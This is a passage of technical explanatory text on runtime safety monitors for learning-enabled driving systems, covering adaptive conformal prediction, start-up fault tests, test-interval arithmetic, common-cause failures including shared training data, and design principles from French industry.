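A forecaster can also become overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. Adaptive conformal prediction widens the predicted range after too many misses and narrows it again when the forecasts improve. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) combines this method with continued training during operation and reports high recall and timely alarms, even on unfamiliar data, with a smaller loss of precision. But the range widens only after errors, which may be too late to protect the first pedestrian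 a car encounters in sudden fog. Continued training also changes the monitor after its approval, so engineers would have to show that each change is safe.

### Faults in the monitor itself

A monitor can fail by raising constant alarms or by raising none, and the second failure is harder to notice. A heartbeat only shows whether the monitor's program is still running, so it would not reveal a threshold set a thousand times too high.

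Start-up tests can find such faults. Before the car moves, the computer sends each monitor a stored example of a fault, such as ten identical frames, a six-metre pedestrian or an activation far outside its limits, and checks that the right alarm arrives in time. It should also send a normal example, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would pass the first test. The test should include the path from the alarm to the brake controller, without applying the brakes.

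Frequent tests shorten the time a dead monitor remains in use. If a monitor fails silently at a rate λ and the car tests it every T hours, it is out of action for an average share of about

λ × T / 2.

If a monitor fails once in 10,000 hours and is tested every 400 driving hours, it will have an undetected failure for an average of 2% of driving time. Testing it before each one-hour drive reduces this to 0.005%, provided that the test catches every such failure. The test program also needs protection, because if it kept sending stored images after the car had moved off, the monitor would check those instead of live images.

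Separate hardware prevents some shared failures. A monitor with its own processor, memory, clock and power supply can keep working when the detector's computer crashes. Isolated memory on a shared chip costs less and protects against faulty software, but not against a power failure or an overheated chip. Even a small proportion of failures with a shared cause can make joint failure much more likely. If two components each fail 1% of the time independently, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each component's failures come from a cause that disables both, the figure rises to about 0.11%.

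Shared training data is a less visible common cause of failure. Suppose the training images include many wheelchair users whom the labellers forgot to mark as pedestrians. The detector learns to ignore them, and an autoencoder monitor trained on the same images learns to treat them as normal, so it does not flag the people the detector misses. Running the two networks on separate processors would not remove either error. Independently labelled test data can expose the problem, and a geometric lidar check avoids it because it is not trained on the images.

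Two of the design principles that Kaakai and Raffi collected from French industry are that a monitor must not share a dangerous cause of failure with the function it monitors, and must not itself make the system unacceptably unsafe. The second is especially hard to meet when the monitor can brake. An engineer can reduce the danger by restricting how hard and how long one monitor may brake without confirmation, but must still allow enough braking to protect a person whom only that monitor has detected.
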